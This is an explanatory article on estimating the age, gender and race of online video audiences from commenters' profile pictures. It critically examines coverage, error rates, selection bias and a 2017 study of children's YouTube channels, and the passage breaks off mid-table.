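# Estimating the age, gender and race of online video audiences from profile pictures: method, reliability and ethics

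## What is measured and why researchers use profile pictures

Audience estimation from profile pictures is a method for describing an online video's audience without surveying them. A researcher collects the comments under a set of videos, downloads the commenters' profile pictures, and runs software that estimates age, gender and race from each face. The researcher then combines the results to estimate what percentage of the audience are women, teenagers, or white, Black or Asian people. Researchers were applying face software to Twitter profile pictures by 2014 and have since used the method on YouTube.

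Researchers use profile pictures because outsiders can see far less about an audience than the platform can. YouTube gives each channel's owner a breakdown of logged-in viewers by age and gender. Google's *Dimensions*, the reference page for these reports, lists seven age bands, from 13–17 up to 65 and over, and three values for gender (female, male and user-specified), but has no entry for race. The organisers of an academic conference on programming languages could therefore report one week's views and watch time by age, gender and country in *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020). An outsider could not have retrieved those figures, because Google's *YouTube Analytics API* requires the channel owner's authorisation. Even for owners, YouTube may withhold age and gender when a video has too little data, according to Google's *Understand limited data in YouTube Analytics*.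 Since 9 March 2026, Google has also included users whom YouTube estimates to be under 18 in the age bands, so some of the owner's data now relies on estimates too.

People outside the platform can see a video's view count and comments. According to Google's *Comments*, each comment comes with the commenter's display name, the web address of their profile picture, a link to their channel, the text, the number of likes and the dates. There is no field for the commenter's age, gender or race.

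A name can often suggest a user's gender, but age and race are harder to guess. In *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees*, a study of Twitter users in New York, An and Weber (2016) note that guessing them usually requires training a classifier, which becomes daunting when users write in many languages. Many accounts also have no real name. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) cites earlier work in which 66% of users lacked one. With a picture of a face, one program can estimate age, gender and race, whatever language the user writes in.

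### Detecting, analysing and recognising faces

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face and where it is. Face analysis estimates attributes such as age, gender or race from that face without establishing whose it is. Face recognition, in the strict sense, matches a face to a known person. In *FATE*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanaoka (2025) distinguishes recognition, which concerns who is in an image, from analysis, which concerns what can be learned about that person. Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)* that recognition software compares two photographs and that its developers train it for a different goal than analysis software.

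Audience estimation needs detection and then analysis. It does not need recognition, because no step requires knowing who anyone is.

The literature does not always distinguish estimating attributes from a face from recognising whose face it is. Araújo, Almeida and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing videos, audience and advertising in Youtube channels for kids*, write of "face recognition tools", although they only estimated attributes. Readers should therefore judge such a study by what the software returned rather than by what the paper calls it. Most of the studies below used Face++, an online service that, according to *The Effect of Pets on Happiness* (2016), offers detection, analysis and recognition together. A researcher who wants only age labels may be sending pictures to a company that also has the means to recognise the people in them.

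### Whom the figures describe

A viewer is anyone who watches a video. A commenter is a user who has left a comment. Araújo and colleagues point out that YouTube requires people to sign in to comment but not to watch. Only some commenters have a profile picture with a usable face. The rest show a cartoon, a pet or a football badge, or have no picture.

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video, 200 of them comment, and the software finds a usable face in 60 of their profile pictures. Coverage, the share of commenters with a usable face, is 30%, but those 60 people are only 0.6% of the viewers. Real coverage can be much lower, and was under 5% in the 2017 YouTube study.

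Each step that narrows the sample can change the mix of people in it, in ways that better face software cannot correct. People who comment may differ in age from those who watch silently, and those who post their own face may differ from those who post a cartoon.

### The procedure

A study runs through eight steps.

1. Choose the videos or channels. This choice fixes which audience the results can describe.
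2. Collect the comments and the replies to them, then reduce them to distinct accounts, because one person may comment many times.
3. Fetch the profile pictures. A comment carries only the picture's address, and addresses go stale. *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (2017), a study of inequality on Twitter, lost 4.3 million of about 6.3 million users because they had no picture or had changed it since the first collection.
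4. Detect faces. Researchers usually drop pictures with no face, and also those with several, since nothing shows which face belongs to the account holder. The study of pet owners on Instagram went further and kept only pictures whose single face filled more than a tenth of the image.
5. Label each face. Face++, as the Twitter studies used it, returned male or female, one of three races (Asian, Black or White) and a number for age.
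6. Check the labels on a validation sample, a set of pictures from the study itself whose true attributes the researcher establishes independently.
7. Add up the labels by video, channel or country.
8. Report the shares together with the coverage and the error rates.

Researchers have to establish that a study is permitted before they download the first picture. Step 3 puts copies of strangers' faces on the researcher's computer, and step 5 often sends them to an outside company. The platform's terms, an ethics board or the law can each rule out a study, but a refusal after the download doesn't undo it. Papers tend to address permission as Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) do in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, by stating that the collection is consistent with the terms of X (formerly Twitter) and describing the work as minimal-risk research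 on human subjects.

Step 6 is the easiest to do badly. For *Who Makes Trends?* (2017), a study of the people behind Twitter's trending topics, three volunteers labelled 100 randomly chosen profile pictures. Face++ matched the volunteers' majority on gender for 88% of the pictures, on race for 79% and on age group for 68%. The program's average confidence was higher, at 95% for gender and 86% for race. With only 100 pictures, some of that gap could be chance, but it is a reason to check a program's labels rather than rely on its confidence.

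On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the volunteers' agreement with one another was 1.0 on gender, 0.865 on race and only 0.58 on age group. These scores measure how far people agreed with each other about Twitter pictures, not how well Face++ works. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018), which applied the method to the social network Gab, mistakenly cites the gender and race scores as evidence that Face++ works.

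Some checks take less work. For example, *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017) kept only users for whom Face++ and a Microsoft program gave the same answer. This removes many doubtful cases but leaves every mistake the two programs share.

### From Twitter to video

In an early use by demographers, *Inferring International and Internal Migration Patterns from Twitter Data* (Zagheni, Garimella and colleagues, 2014) used Face++ to estimate the age and gender of people in a sample of about 500,000 Twitter users. Face++ could evaluate the pictures of 21,553 of them. It classified about 63% as male and estimated an average age of 26.2 for men and 19.7 for women. The researchers offered these figures as only a general idea of the population. They wrote that estimates for individuals were quite uncertain, but that errors in opposite directions may cancel out in a large group. They also noted that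 this fails when people leave old pictures up, because old pictures shift all the age estimates in the same direction.

An and Weber scaled the method up to 346,050 New York users and justified it by calling the labels "noisy-at-individual but stable-in-aggregate". Nearly all later work has depended on that being true. By 2017 the method was close to routine on Twitter. *White, Man, and Highly Followed* applied it to the pictures of almost two million American users, and in the same year Araújo and colleagues used it on the commenters on children's YouTube channels.

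TikTok needed a different approach because users' faces often appear in the videos themselves. In *Dancing to the Partisan Beat*, Medina Serrano, Papakyriakopoulos and Hegelich (2020) took a still image every two seconds from political videos and ran Microsoft's face service on the images that showed the user's face. For each user, they averaged the estimated ages and took the most frequent gender. Using several images per person should make the estimates more stable. The study describes the people who posted the videos, not those who watched them.

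The newest version of the method replaces specialised face software with general-purpose AI models. For each of 263 X users, Yang and colleagues gave the models a name, self-description, three posts and profile picture, and asked for the user's age group, gender and race. With all of this information, the models matched human annotators on gender for 98% of users and on race for 85%. Without the picture, the figures were 97% and 80%. The picture's contribution is hard to isolate because the researchers also switched models when they added it. The sample was also easier to classify than real-world users, because the researchers had replaced every user whose age, gender or race was ambiguous.

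### Who wants the results

Child-protection researchers want to know whether children too young to hold an account are active on a platform, and around which videos, because these children may see advertising that is illegal in some countries. The owner's reports are little help, even to researchers who can get them, because the youngest age band starts at 13. Araújo and colleagues hoped that policy makers would use their findings to judge whether children need more protection online.

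Advertisers sort consumers into segments by age and gender and would use audience estimates to decide which channels to pay for. They are also interested in analysing faces outside profile pictures. The applications Hanaoka and colleagues list include displays that match an advertisement to the age of the person in front of them, and age statistics for visitors to places such as cinemas.

Social scientists mostly want to compare groups. An and Weber found that the hashtag #blacklivesmatter ranked fourth among users the software had labelled African American and nineteenth among those it had labelled white, a difference that an overall ranking hides. Wrong labels put some members of each group in the other, which usually makes the groups look more alike than they are. A comparison can still be useful despite these errors, but they are a much bigger problem when researchers want to count children.

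### Measuring the errors

A confusion matrix is a table showing how often each true category receives each label. An and Weber supply the material for one. They searched Twitter users' self-descriptions for words such as "mother" or "dad", which gave them 2,433 women and 2,033 men, and Face++ labelled 82% of the women and 86% of the men correctly. If everyone else received the opposite label, the counts are roughly these:

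| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,995 | 438 | 2,433 |
| Men | 285 | 1,748 | 2,033 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of a group's true members whom the software labels as members. For women it is 1,995 out of 2,433, or 82%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the software wrongly labels as members. The software labeled 285 of the 2,033 men as women, a rate of 14%. Some of these errors may come from the word search rather than Face++, since the search could count a man who writes about his wife as a woman.

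The table also allows a small test of "stable-in-aggregate". Although 723 people in it are mislabeled, most of the mistakes offset one another, so women make up 54.5% of the sample and 51.1% of the labels.

That works when two groups are of similar size, but not when one is much smaller. If 50 of 1,000 commenters are children under 13, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would correctly label 40 of them as children, but it would also label 95 of the other 950 people as children. The study would report that 13.5% of commenters are children when the true share is 5%, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. About 70% of the people it counted as children would be 13 or older.

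When age is estimated as a number, the error can be measured by the mean absolute error, which is the average difference in years between estimated and true age, regardless of whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the software estimates three people aged 10, 16 and 40 as 14, 15 and 33, it is wrong by 4, 1 and 7 years, and the mean absolute error is 4. For five programs that Hanaoka lists, it ranged from 3.0 to 5.5 years. However, NIST is mainly interested in people posing deliberately for a camera, and a profile picture may be a holiday snapshot with sunglasses. Yang and colleagues report 5.5 years for their full set of inputs, but they replaced each age band with its midpoint before calculating the error, so their figure is not directly comparable with NIST's.

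Hanaoka cautions that the mean absolute error is only a generic indicator, because errors can skew toward overestimating or underestimating age. Hanaoka points to measures suited to the use, such as the false positive rate at a given age limit. Researchers studying children on YouTube need to know how many 14- and 15-year-olds the software classifies as under 13, which the mean absolute error does not measure.

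## A full example: the 2017 study of children's YouTube channels

Araújo and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, wanted to know which products children's YouTube channels promote and to whom. Popular YouTubers recommend toys, snacks and games in videos that do not look like advertisements, and Brazilian law treats advertising aimed at children under 12 as abusive and therefore illegal. The researchers also asked whether anyone could measure the percentage of children in the audience.

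### From 41 channels to 138,534 faces

Experts in children's rights chose 41 channels aimed at children, 24 of them Brazilian and 17 in English from the United States and the United Kingdom. They chose channels that were popular and showed signs that they might be using advertising strategies, so the results may not represent children's YouTube as a whole.

The team collected up to 500 of each channel's latest videos, the most that YouTube's data service would return, along with their comments and replies. They then downloaded the commenters' profile pictures and sent them to Face++.

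| | Brazil | US and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 24 | 17 |
| Videos | 7,664 | 5,184 |
| Views | 4.6 billion | 37.4 billion |
| Comments | 10,940,565 | 3,569,553 |
| Commenters | 2,982,595 | 2,013,419 |
| Faces | 129,286 | 9,248 |
| Faces per 100 commenters | 4.3 | 0.46 |

The last row shows the coverage, which follows from the two rows above it. Coverage is more than nine times as high for Brazil as for the English-language channels, and the paper does not explain why. Any comparison between the countries is therefore between a small fraction of one group of commenters and a far smaller fraction of another.

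Even the coverage figures are slightly uncertain. The authors say they extracted age, race and gender for "each face in the photo", but do not explain how they handled pictures of several people. If they kept every face, a family portrait would count as three or four commenters.

The charts of age, gender and race include only people who commented on videos that counted as mentioning a product. To identify these videos, the team took the 1,000 or so most common tags in each language, mostly keywords that channel owners had attached to their videos, and checked by hand whether each tag fitted one of 23 product categories, such as toys, fast food or make-up. In the Brazilian set 219 of 1,055 tags did, and in the English-language set 249 of 1,010. A video counted if it had at least one of these tags, which gave 6,017 Brazilian videos and 4,109 English-language ones, or nearly 80% of each set.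 The authors call them videos "with advertisement", although a tag such as "Disney toys" could equally belong to a child's unpaid review. They don't report how many faces remained after this step, so the face counts in the table are only upper limits on the number behind the charts.

### What the charts showed

Women outnumbered men among the commenters in both sets, by a wider margin in Brazil. The share of women ranged from 52% on one Brazilian channel to 90% on one English-language channel. Videos about games drew the highest proportion of men, but most of their commenters were still women.

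White commenters were the largest racial group in both sets, and the percentage of Black commenters was very small. Araújo and colleagues present this as evidence of "racial and gender bias" in the sample. Showing bias would require comparing their percentages with the population of each country or with YouTube's users as a whole, which they do not do. The small percentage of Black commenters could mean that few Black people watch these channels. It could also mean that Black viewers comment less, that they use a photo of their face less often, or that Face++ misses or mislabels their faces more often.

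The authors wanted to separate children too young for an account from teenagers who could have one with a parent's supervision. They describe their age groups as children "under 12", people from 13 to 18, and people from 19 to 30. This wording leaves out 12-year-olds and groups 18-year-old adults with minors. The two sets had similar age profiles, except that the second-largest group was 13-to-18-year-olds in the Brazilian set and 19-to-30-year-olds in the English-language set. On some channels, including one Brazilian and one English-language channel, children made up nearly 70% of the labelled audience.

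The study's most striking figure, that 70%, is hard to assess without knowing how many faces it is based on. The 17 English-language channels had an average of 544 faces each before the restriction to product videos, and some will have had far fewer. With 50 faces, sampling error alone would give a margin of about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

The researchers also counted positive and negative words in the English comments and found that positive words seemed to become less common as the commenters' estimated age rose. Any error in the age estimates affects that result.

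### The lower-bound argument

Araújo and colleagues knew that their data were incomplete but argued that they could still use them. They treated each label as "evidence", so if Face++ labels a commenter's picture as that of a ten-year-old, this is evidence that a ten-year-old is commenting. They wanted such evidence to be conservative, and they concluded that "all our figures are lower bounds of the actual evidence counts". They accepted that such figures cannot support an analysis that needs accurate counts, but thought the figures could still show that something occurs.

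This reasoning works when every identification is correct. If an ecologist photographs 30 different otters in a river, at least 30 otters live there, however many stayed out of sight. Face software, however, also sees otters where there are none. Let C be the number of children among the commenters. Let M be the children whom the procedure misses, either because they show no usable face or because the software labels them as older. Let F be the older people whom it labels as children. Then:

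number labelled as children = C − M + F

The result is a lower bound on C only if F is no larger than M. Low coverage helps by making M large, but whether M is large enough depends on how many children there are, which is what the study was meant to estimate.

The Brazilian figures can illustrate the problem. We assume that children show their faces as often as other commenters do, and reuse the invented sensitivity of 80% and false positive rate of 10% from the earlier example of 1,000 commenters. The study measured neither rate.

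| True number of children among 2,982,595 commenters | Number labelled as children | Is it a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 29,826 (1%) | 13,833 | Yes |
| 2,983 (0.1%) | 13,019 | No |
| 0 | 12,929 | No |

The software counts about 13,000 children in every case, because nearly all of them are false positives. Even in the first row, where the lower bound holds, about 93% of the people counted as children are older. A large count alone therefore cannot show that any children were present.

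The channels with a child share near 70% are better evidence, because a false positive rate of 10% could not produce such a figure. If none of a channel's commenters were children, Face++ would have to mislabel 70% of them to reach it, which is hard to imagine unless most were barely 13. The software may also err in the other direction. Jung, An and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools for Inferring Gender*, found that Face++ and three rival programs tended to overestimate the ages of young people, which would make them miss children more often than they labelled older people as children. But the age brackets in that test started at 13, so it is weak evidence about younger faces.

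A second kind of false positive occurs when parents use photographs of their children as profile pictures. Face++ may correctly label a six-year-old's face when the person commenting is 35. In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures* (2017), human checkers judged that only about 80% of the Twitter profile pictures in which Face++ had found a face probably showed the account holder. The proportion could well be lower on channels that families watch together.

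Shared accounts also hide children. Araújo and colleagues write that most of the millions of children who watch YouTube use their parents' accounts. A child who comments from such an account may appear in the data with a mother's face, or with no face. This adds to M and so makes the lower bound more likely to hold, but it also weakens the link between the face and the commenter, on which the whole procedure depends.

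The argument fails for percentages even with perfect software. The age groups' shares add up to 100%, so if one is too low, another must be too high, and they cannot all be lower bounds. Suppose that a channel has 1,000 commenters, of whom 100 are children, and that 30 of the children and 20 of the others show their faces. Error-free software would count 30 children, which is a valid lower bound, but it would report that children make up 60% of the audience, when the true figure is 10%.

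Dividing the number of correctly identified children by *all* the commenters, including those with no face in their profile picture, would still give a valid minimum for the share of children. In the example, it is 3%. In the real study, even if every face had belonged to a child, this minimum would have been only 4.3% for the Brazilian commenters and 0.46% for the English-language ones.

The authors' main audience findings are percentages of the first kind, and their comparisons between countries, genders and races need accuracy that they said their figures lacked. The argument suits the narrower claim that some children under 13 were commenting. To support even that claim properly, they would have needed to check a random sample of the faces labelled as children. If the checkers had confirmed 60 out of 100, a defensible minimum for the number of children's faces would have been 60% of all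 those labelled as children, less a margin for sampling error.

### What the authors did not check

The study has no validation sample. The only accuracy figure it gives for Face++ is "over 90% for face detection", which does not measure whether the program can tell an 11-year-old from a 14-year-old. For this figure, the study cites research on Instagram, which Georgia Tech's *Face It* (2014) describes. Those researchers ran face-detection software on people's photos, not their profile pictures, to find out whether pictures with faces attract more likes and comments.

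Araújo and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They note that many users do not have a real photo, and that coverage and accuracy are the key issues for any such method. They say future work should evaluate how the peculiarities of profile pictures affect Face++.

They report no consent from the people pictured and no ethics review. They summarise COPPA, the American children's privacy law, as forbidding the collection of data about anyone under 13 without a parent's consent. However, they apply it only to websites and do not discuss what it might mean for their own collection of children's faces. Liu, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?*, do address ethics review, explaining that they sought no approval because they used only public data and did not interact with users.

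### How later researchers used it

The study did draw attention to children on a service whose rules excluded them. In most countries the minimum age for an account was 13. In Brazil, as the authors point out, YouTube's terms at the time restricted the service to adults, although some of its most popular channels there were for children. The study brought together the advertising, the comments and the age rules of three countries, which gave child-protection researchers a source to cite. Criança e Consumo, a Brazilian site on children and consumption, lists the paper in its library.

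Later papers present the study's findings as more certain than the study itself did. Its authors list the identification of children among their contributions, but they conclude only that the work could lead to a debate about Google's age limit "if it is confirmed" that under-13s are active, and that children, if they are using the platform, can be exposed to advertising, inappropriate content and privacy problems. Tur-Viñes, Núñez-Gómez and González-Río (2018) wrote in *Kid influencers on YouTube. A space for responsibility* that the study confirms the "incessant presence" of children under 13. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), which trained software to detect disturbing videos aimed at toddlers, cites it as concluding that under-13s use YouTube and are exposed to all three risks. Liu and colleagues describe it as an investigation of "viewers" and say it concluded that children under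 13 are "easily exposed" to inappropriate information and advertisements. The study looked only at commenters and did not measure how much inappropriate content the videos contained.

None of these three passages mentions Face++, the coverage or the missing validation. Their broad point may still be right. Liu and colleagues also cite a Pew Research survey in which 81% of parents of young children said their children watched videos on YouTube. The survey is evidence that children watch YouTube, but it does not establish that children under 13 hold accounts or write comments, which is what the face labels were supposed to show.

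Nobody can now repeat the study on the same kind of video. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had violated children's privacy, according to Next TV's *YouTube Restricts Features on Child-Directed Videos*. In January 2020 YouTube began requiring all creators to state whether their videos are made for kids, and treating data from anyone who watches such a video as a child's. It also turned off comments on these videos, according to Internet Matters' *updated privacy settings for children on youtube*. A researcher looking for children among commenters today has to use videos for a general audience, where children are likely to be a smaller minority and false positives will distort the count more.

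## Who is counted: from viewers to pictures with a face

Selection bias occurs when the people who drop out of a sample differ from those who remain. How much it matters depends on how many drop out and how they differ.

### Viewers who never comment

Nobody outside YouTube can measure what share of a video's viewers comment. *Exploring the Influence of Online Videos on Parents or Caregivers* (2024) notes that YouTube does not disclose how many different people viewed a video. The view count is a poor substitute because a toddler may watch the same song forty times. The 2017 study of children's channels found one commenter for every 1,547 views in Brazil and one for every 18,576 views in the English-language set, but neither ratio gives the share of viewers who commented.

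Surveys give some idea of who comments. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, classes social media users as active if they share, comment or post. In Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025), 29% of users aged 8 to 17 were active, and 85% of those commented. The active share rose from 21% at ages 8 to 12 to 38% at ages 16 and 17. A year later, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) put the active share for all 8-to-17-year-olds at 34%. Ofcom reported in April 2026 that 49% of adult users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024.

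These figures cover social media in general, and the adult and child surveys may not have asked the question in the same way. Still, they suggest that younger children are much less likely to comment than older viewers, so the commenters on a video will tend to be older than its audience. Comparisons between years also need caution given the fall among adults, since the mix of commenters can change while the audience stays the same.

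Gender matters too, and its effect varies between videos. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) found that women wrote 36.2% of the comments on female YouTubers' science videos but only 16.3% of those on male YouTubers' videos. On TikTok the shares were almost equal, at 41.6% and 39.6%. An algorithm could identify the gender of only 36.1% of users, so these figures leave out most users. The comments alone don't show whether women watch the men's YouTube videos less or watch them without commenting. A researcher who treated commenters as representative of viewers would report that about five in six viewers of those videos are men.

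Counting accounts can also overstate the number of people. Ofcom found that 56% of British 8-to-17-year-olds with a profile had more than one on the same platform, often because they kept one for their parents to see. A child who comments from two accounts can be counted twice, even after repeat comments from the same account are removed.

### Commenters without a usable face

Coverage varies enormously between studies:

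| Study | Starting group | Size | With a face | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and Weber | Active Twitter users in New York | 767,300 | 377,410 | 49% |
| *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* | Gab users with a picture link | 82,215 | 35,493 | 43% |
| *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* | All Gab users collected | 171,920 | 35,493 | 21% |
| *Inferring Social Media Users’ Demographics from Profile Pictures* | Twitter users who replied to or retweeted a media company | 10,309 | 3,177 (exactly one face) | 31% |
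| Araújo and colleagues | YouTube commenters, Brazil | 2,982,595 | 129,286 | 4.3% |
| Araújo and colleagues | YouTube commenters, US and UK | 2,013,419 | 9,248 | 0.46% |

Some of the spread in these rates comes from the choice of starting group. Including users without a picture link halves the Gab rate. An and Weber had already removed accounts that were new, had fewer than ten tweets or had been inactive for three months, which may well be less likely to have a photograph. Counting pictures with several faces would raise the 31% rate to 35%.

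The kind of profile picture people choose also varies by platform. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* compared the pictures that members of About.me, a site for listing one's online profiles, used on different networks. On LinkedIn, 90% of the pictures were portraits of one person, compared with less than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. Group portraits made up 15% of Facebook pictures and under 1% of LinkedIn pictures. The study did not include YouTube, where people may have even less reason to show their faces.

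Custom alone is unlikely to explain the YouTube figures. At the Gab study's lower rate of 21%, the English-language channels would have produced about 416,000 faces, 45 times the number reported. Araújo and colleagues do not explain the low coverage or the ninefold difference between the two sets. Perhaps Brazilians are more willing to show their faces, many downloads failed, or the team sent only some of the English-language pictures to Face++. The paper gives the numbers of commenters and faces, but not how many pictures were downloaded or sent to Face++, so readers cannot tell which of these happened.

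A study can avoid this by reporting the count at every step: distinct commenters, pictures downloaded, pictures that are not a default icon, pictures sent to the software, pictures with at least one face, and pictures with exactly one face. If far fewer pictures were sent than downloaded, that would suggest a technical fault, which the researcher could fix.

The software itself misses some users. *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures* examined 2,488 pictures in which Face++ had found no face, and judged that 688 of them, or 28%, probably did show the user. In 250 pictures only half the face was visible, in 121 the person wore glasses and in 85 sunglasses. Another 59 showed a complete, recognisable face that Face++ had missed for no obvious reason. If the checked pictures were typical, Face++ missed about 1,860 users in the whole sample, compared with the 3,177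 single faces it found. These misses may not be spread evenly across users. If glasses cause some of them, for example, older people are probably more likely to be missed.

### Who shows a face

The best recent evidence on children comes from Ofcom, which first asked about profile pictures for its 2025 report. Among children aged 3 to 17 with a profile on a social media, messaging, livestreaming or video site, 16% had a photo of themselves that anyone could see. The share was 8% at ages 3 to 7, 14% at ages 8 to 12 and 21% among teenagers. Children under 13 most often used an avatar, such as a cartoon animal (40%), while teenagers most often used a photo that only their contacts could see (37%).

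The choice of profile picture also varied with gender and social class. Girls were more likely than boys to have a contacts-only photo (34% against 25%), and boys were more likely to use an avatar (36% against 30%). Children from households in the higher occupational classes were more likely to have a public photo (18% against 13%).

The effects of commenting and showing a face multiply. Suppose a channel has 1,000 viewers aged 8 to 12 and 1,000 aged 16 or 17, who all behave like Ofcom's respondents. About 210 of the younger group and 380 of the older would be active. If 14% of the active younger viewers and 21% of the active older ones have a public photo, the researcher would have 29 younger faces and 80 older ones. The younger children would be half of the audience but only 27% of the faces, even if the software made no mistakes.

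This calculation is rough because it counts every active user as a commenter, applies the figure for all teenagers to the older group, and assumes that active users are no more likely than others to show their faces. The survey also covers British children on many platforms rather than YouTube commenters. Still, the result does not support the assumption that people of all ages are equally likely to show a face.

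### Faces that belong to someone else

A picture with a single clear face may still not show the commenter. In *Inferring Social Media Users’ Demographics from Profile Pictures*, 775 of the 3,177 users with one detected face had changed their picture before the researchers checked it. Of the other 2,402 pictures, 2,039 showed one person who could reasonably be the account holder. The paper reports this share as 80%, but its counts give 85%. The rest were 180 pictures with several people, 121 of characters such as Superman, and 62 of memes or celebrities.

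The true share is probably lower than 85%, because the checkers accepted any ordinary person who was alone in the picture. They would have accepted a mother's photo of her son, a picture copied from a stranger, or an AI-generated portrait of a nonexistent person. The study did not estimate how common such pictures were, and AI-generated portraits have become far easier to make since 2017. Human checkers cannot reliably spot them. When Ofcom tested teenagers who felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, a quarter failed to identify the AI-generated image.

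On children's channels, the most important mix-ups are within families. Parents who use pictures of their children add false children to the count, and children who use their parents' accounts add false adults. Among British parents whose 3-to-5-year-olds use social media, Ofcom found that 36% use it on the child's behalf, 42% use it together with the child, and only 19% say the child uses it independently. With children that young, it is often unclear who the user is or whose face should represent them.

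Age limits may make the mismatch worse. Since December 2025, Australia has required YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Roy Morgan (2026), an Australian polling company, notes that YouTube's safeguards for children do not apply when a child uses a parent's standard account. If the rule works as intended, Australian children who still comment will mostly do so from an adult's account, and even software that labels every face correctly will record them as adults.

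### How far the missing commenters could change the result

Suppose that 40% of the Brazilian faces in the 2017 study were children's, that Face++ labelled every face correctly and that every face belonged to the commenter. Then 51,714 of the 129,286 commenters with a usable face would be children. The ages of the other 2,853,309 commenters, who have no usable face, would still be unknown.

Children would make up 1.7% of the 2,982,595 commenters (51,714) if none of those without an age estimate were children, and 97.4% if all of them were. The pictures alone cannot rule out any share in between.

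The general formula is:

share of children among commenters = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Here c is the coverage, p is the share of children among the faces, and q is the share among commenters without a usable face. Setting q to 0 and then to 1 gives the two bounds. The distance between them is always 1 − c, whatever the software finds in the faces. With p still at 40%, the bounds at different levels of coverage are:

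| Coverage | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46% (US and UK) | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 4.3% (Brazil) | 1.7% | 97.4% |
| 49% (as in An and Weber) | 19.7% | 70.5% |

An ordinary margin of error does not account for this problem. If the 129,286 faces were a random sample of commenters, the margin around 40% would be about 0.3 percentage points. It looks precise because it measures only random sampling error and assumes that commenters whose pictures show a face resemble the rest.

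A researcher can replace the bounds with a single figure of 40% only by assuming that q equals p, meaning that commenters with no usable face have the same age mix as those with one. Studies that report shares of faces as shares of commenters make this assumption, usually without saying so, although Ofcom's figures give good reason to doubt it.

A weaker assumption is easier to defend. Let r be the rate at which children show a usable face, divided by the rate for everyone else. Then:

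share of children among commenters = p ÷ (p + r × (1 − p))

If children are as likely as others to show a face, r is 1 and the estimate is 40%. If they are half as likely, it is 57%, and if twice as likely, 25%. Assuming that r lies between 0.5 and 2 therefore narrows the range from 1.7–97.4% to 25–57%.

Nobody has measured r for YouTube commenters. Ofcom's rates of 14% for 8-to-12-year-olds and 21% for teenagers would make r two-thirds and raise 40% to 50%. But many of the other commenters on a children's channel may be parents rather than teenagers. Ofcom's survey was also carried out in another country, years later.

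Two channels can be compared without knowing r, provided it is the same on both. The channel with the higher percentage of children among its faces then also has the higher percentage among its commenters, even though the percentages measured from faces are wrong for both. This is the best argument for using the method to rank channels rather than to measure them. It is a weak defence of the 2017 study's comparison between countries, because a ninefold difference in coverage suggests that the users or the processing differed. All of these ranges describe commenters, and a range for viewers would also have to allow for everyone who watched without commenting.

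### The end of comments on children's videos

YouTube closed off the 2017 study's source of data in two steps. On 28 February 2019 it announced that it would switch off comments on videos showing minors, after reports that paedophiles were leaving sexual comments on them. According to Newcomb's *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments* (2019), it had already done so on tens of millions of videos. A small number of creators could keep comments if they moderated them actively and showed a low risk of predatory behaviour (Tubefilter, *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids*, 2019).

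YouTube's second step, the "made for kids" rule it began to apply worldwide on 6 January 2020, depended on a video's intended audience rather than on who appeared in it, as the first step had. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* still lists comments among the features unavailable on these videos. Researchers cannot avoid this by using older videos, because YouTube's *Set your channel or video's audience* requires creators to label their existing videos as well as new ones.

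Children also watch other videos, where comments may be open. When Roy Morgan asked Australians aged 6 to 13 for their favourite channel, 15.2% named MrBeast, and no other channel got much more than 1%. Several of the favourites, including IShowSpeed and FaZe, are not available in YouTube Kids, a separate app for children. A new study could start from a survey like this instead of from channels that experts consider aimed at children.

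Such a study would face a new kind of selection because creators influence which videos have comments open. Creators first decide whether a video is made for kids, although YouTube uses machine learning to help identify such videos and can override a creator's choice. A creator who wants comments and personalised advertising has a reason not to label a video as made for kids. Creators can also turn comments off themselves, as they had on 121 of the videos collected for *Exploring the Influence of Online Videos on Parents or Caregivers*. The count of who drops out now has to begin with the videos, by recording how many of those chosen had comments open.

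## Choosing the software and testing it on profile pictures

Researchers can label profile pictures with a commercial service, a free program that runs on their own computer, or a general-purpose AI model. They have fewer commercial options than Araújo and colleagues had in 2017, because some services have since withdrawn race, gender or age labels. They also need to test accuracy themselves, because many published tests used pictures that are easier to label than a typical commenter's.

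### From a picture to a label

Specialised face software first looks for faces and marks each one with a rectangle. According to Microsoft's face service guide, *Call the Detect API*, the rectangle usually contains the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, but may leave out the ears and chin. Amazon's service, Rekognition, also returns a score for how likely the rectangle is to contain a face rather than something else, such as a tree (AWS, *FaceDetail*).

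To align the face, the software next locates landmarks such as the pupils and the tip of the nose. The direction from the centre of the mouth to the centre of the eyes gives the tilt of the face, and the software can rotate the picture until the face is upright.

A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, typically several hundred. Developers train the network on many labelled faces, adjusting it to reduce its mistakes. The individual numbers rarely have a simple meaning such as "wrinkled" or "bearded", but together they contain the information that helped to predict the labels.

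Finally, a separate output for each attribute converts the list into a score for every category. A face might score 0.9 for female and 0.1 for male, and the program reports the category with the higher score. It can only report categories its developers gave it, so if they gave it three races, it assigns every face to one of the three.

Age allows more than one method. Suppose the network gives a face these probabilities:

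| Age | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
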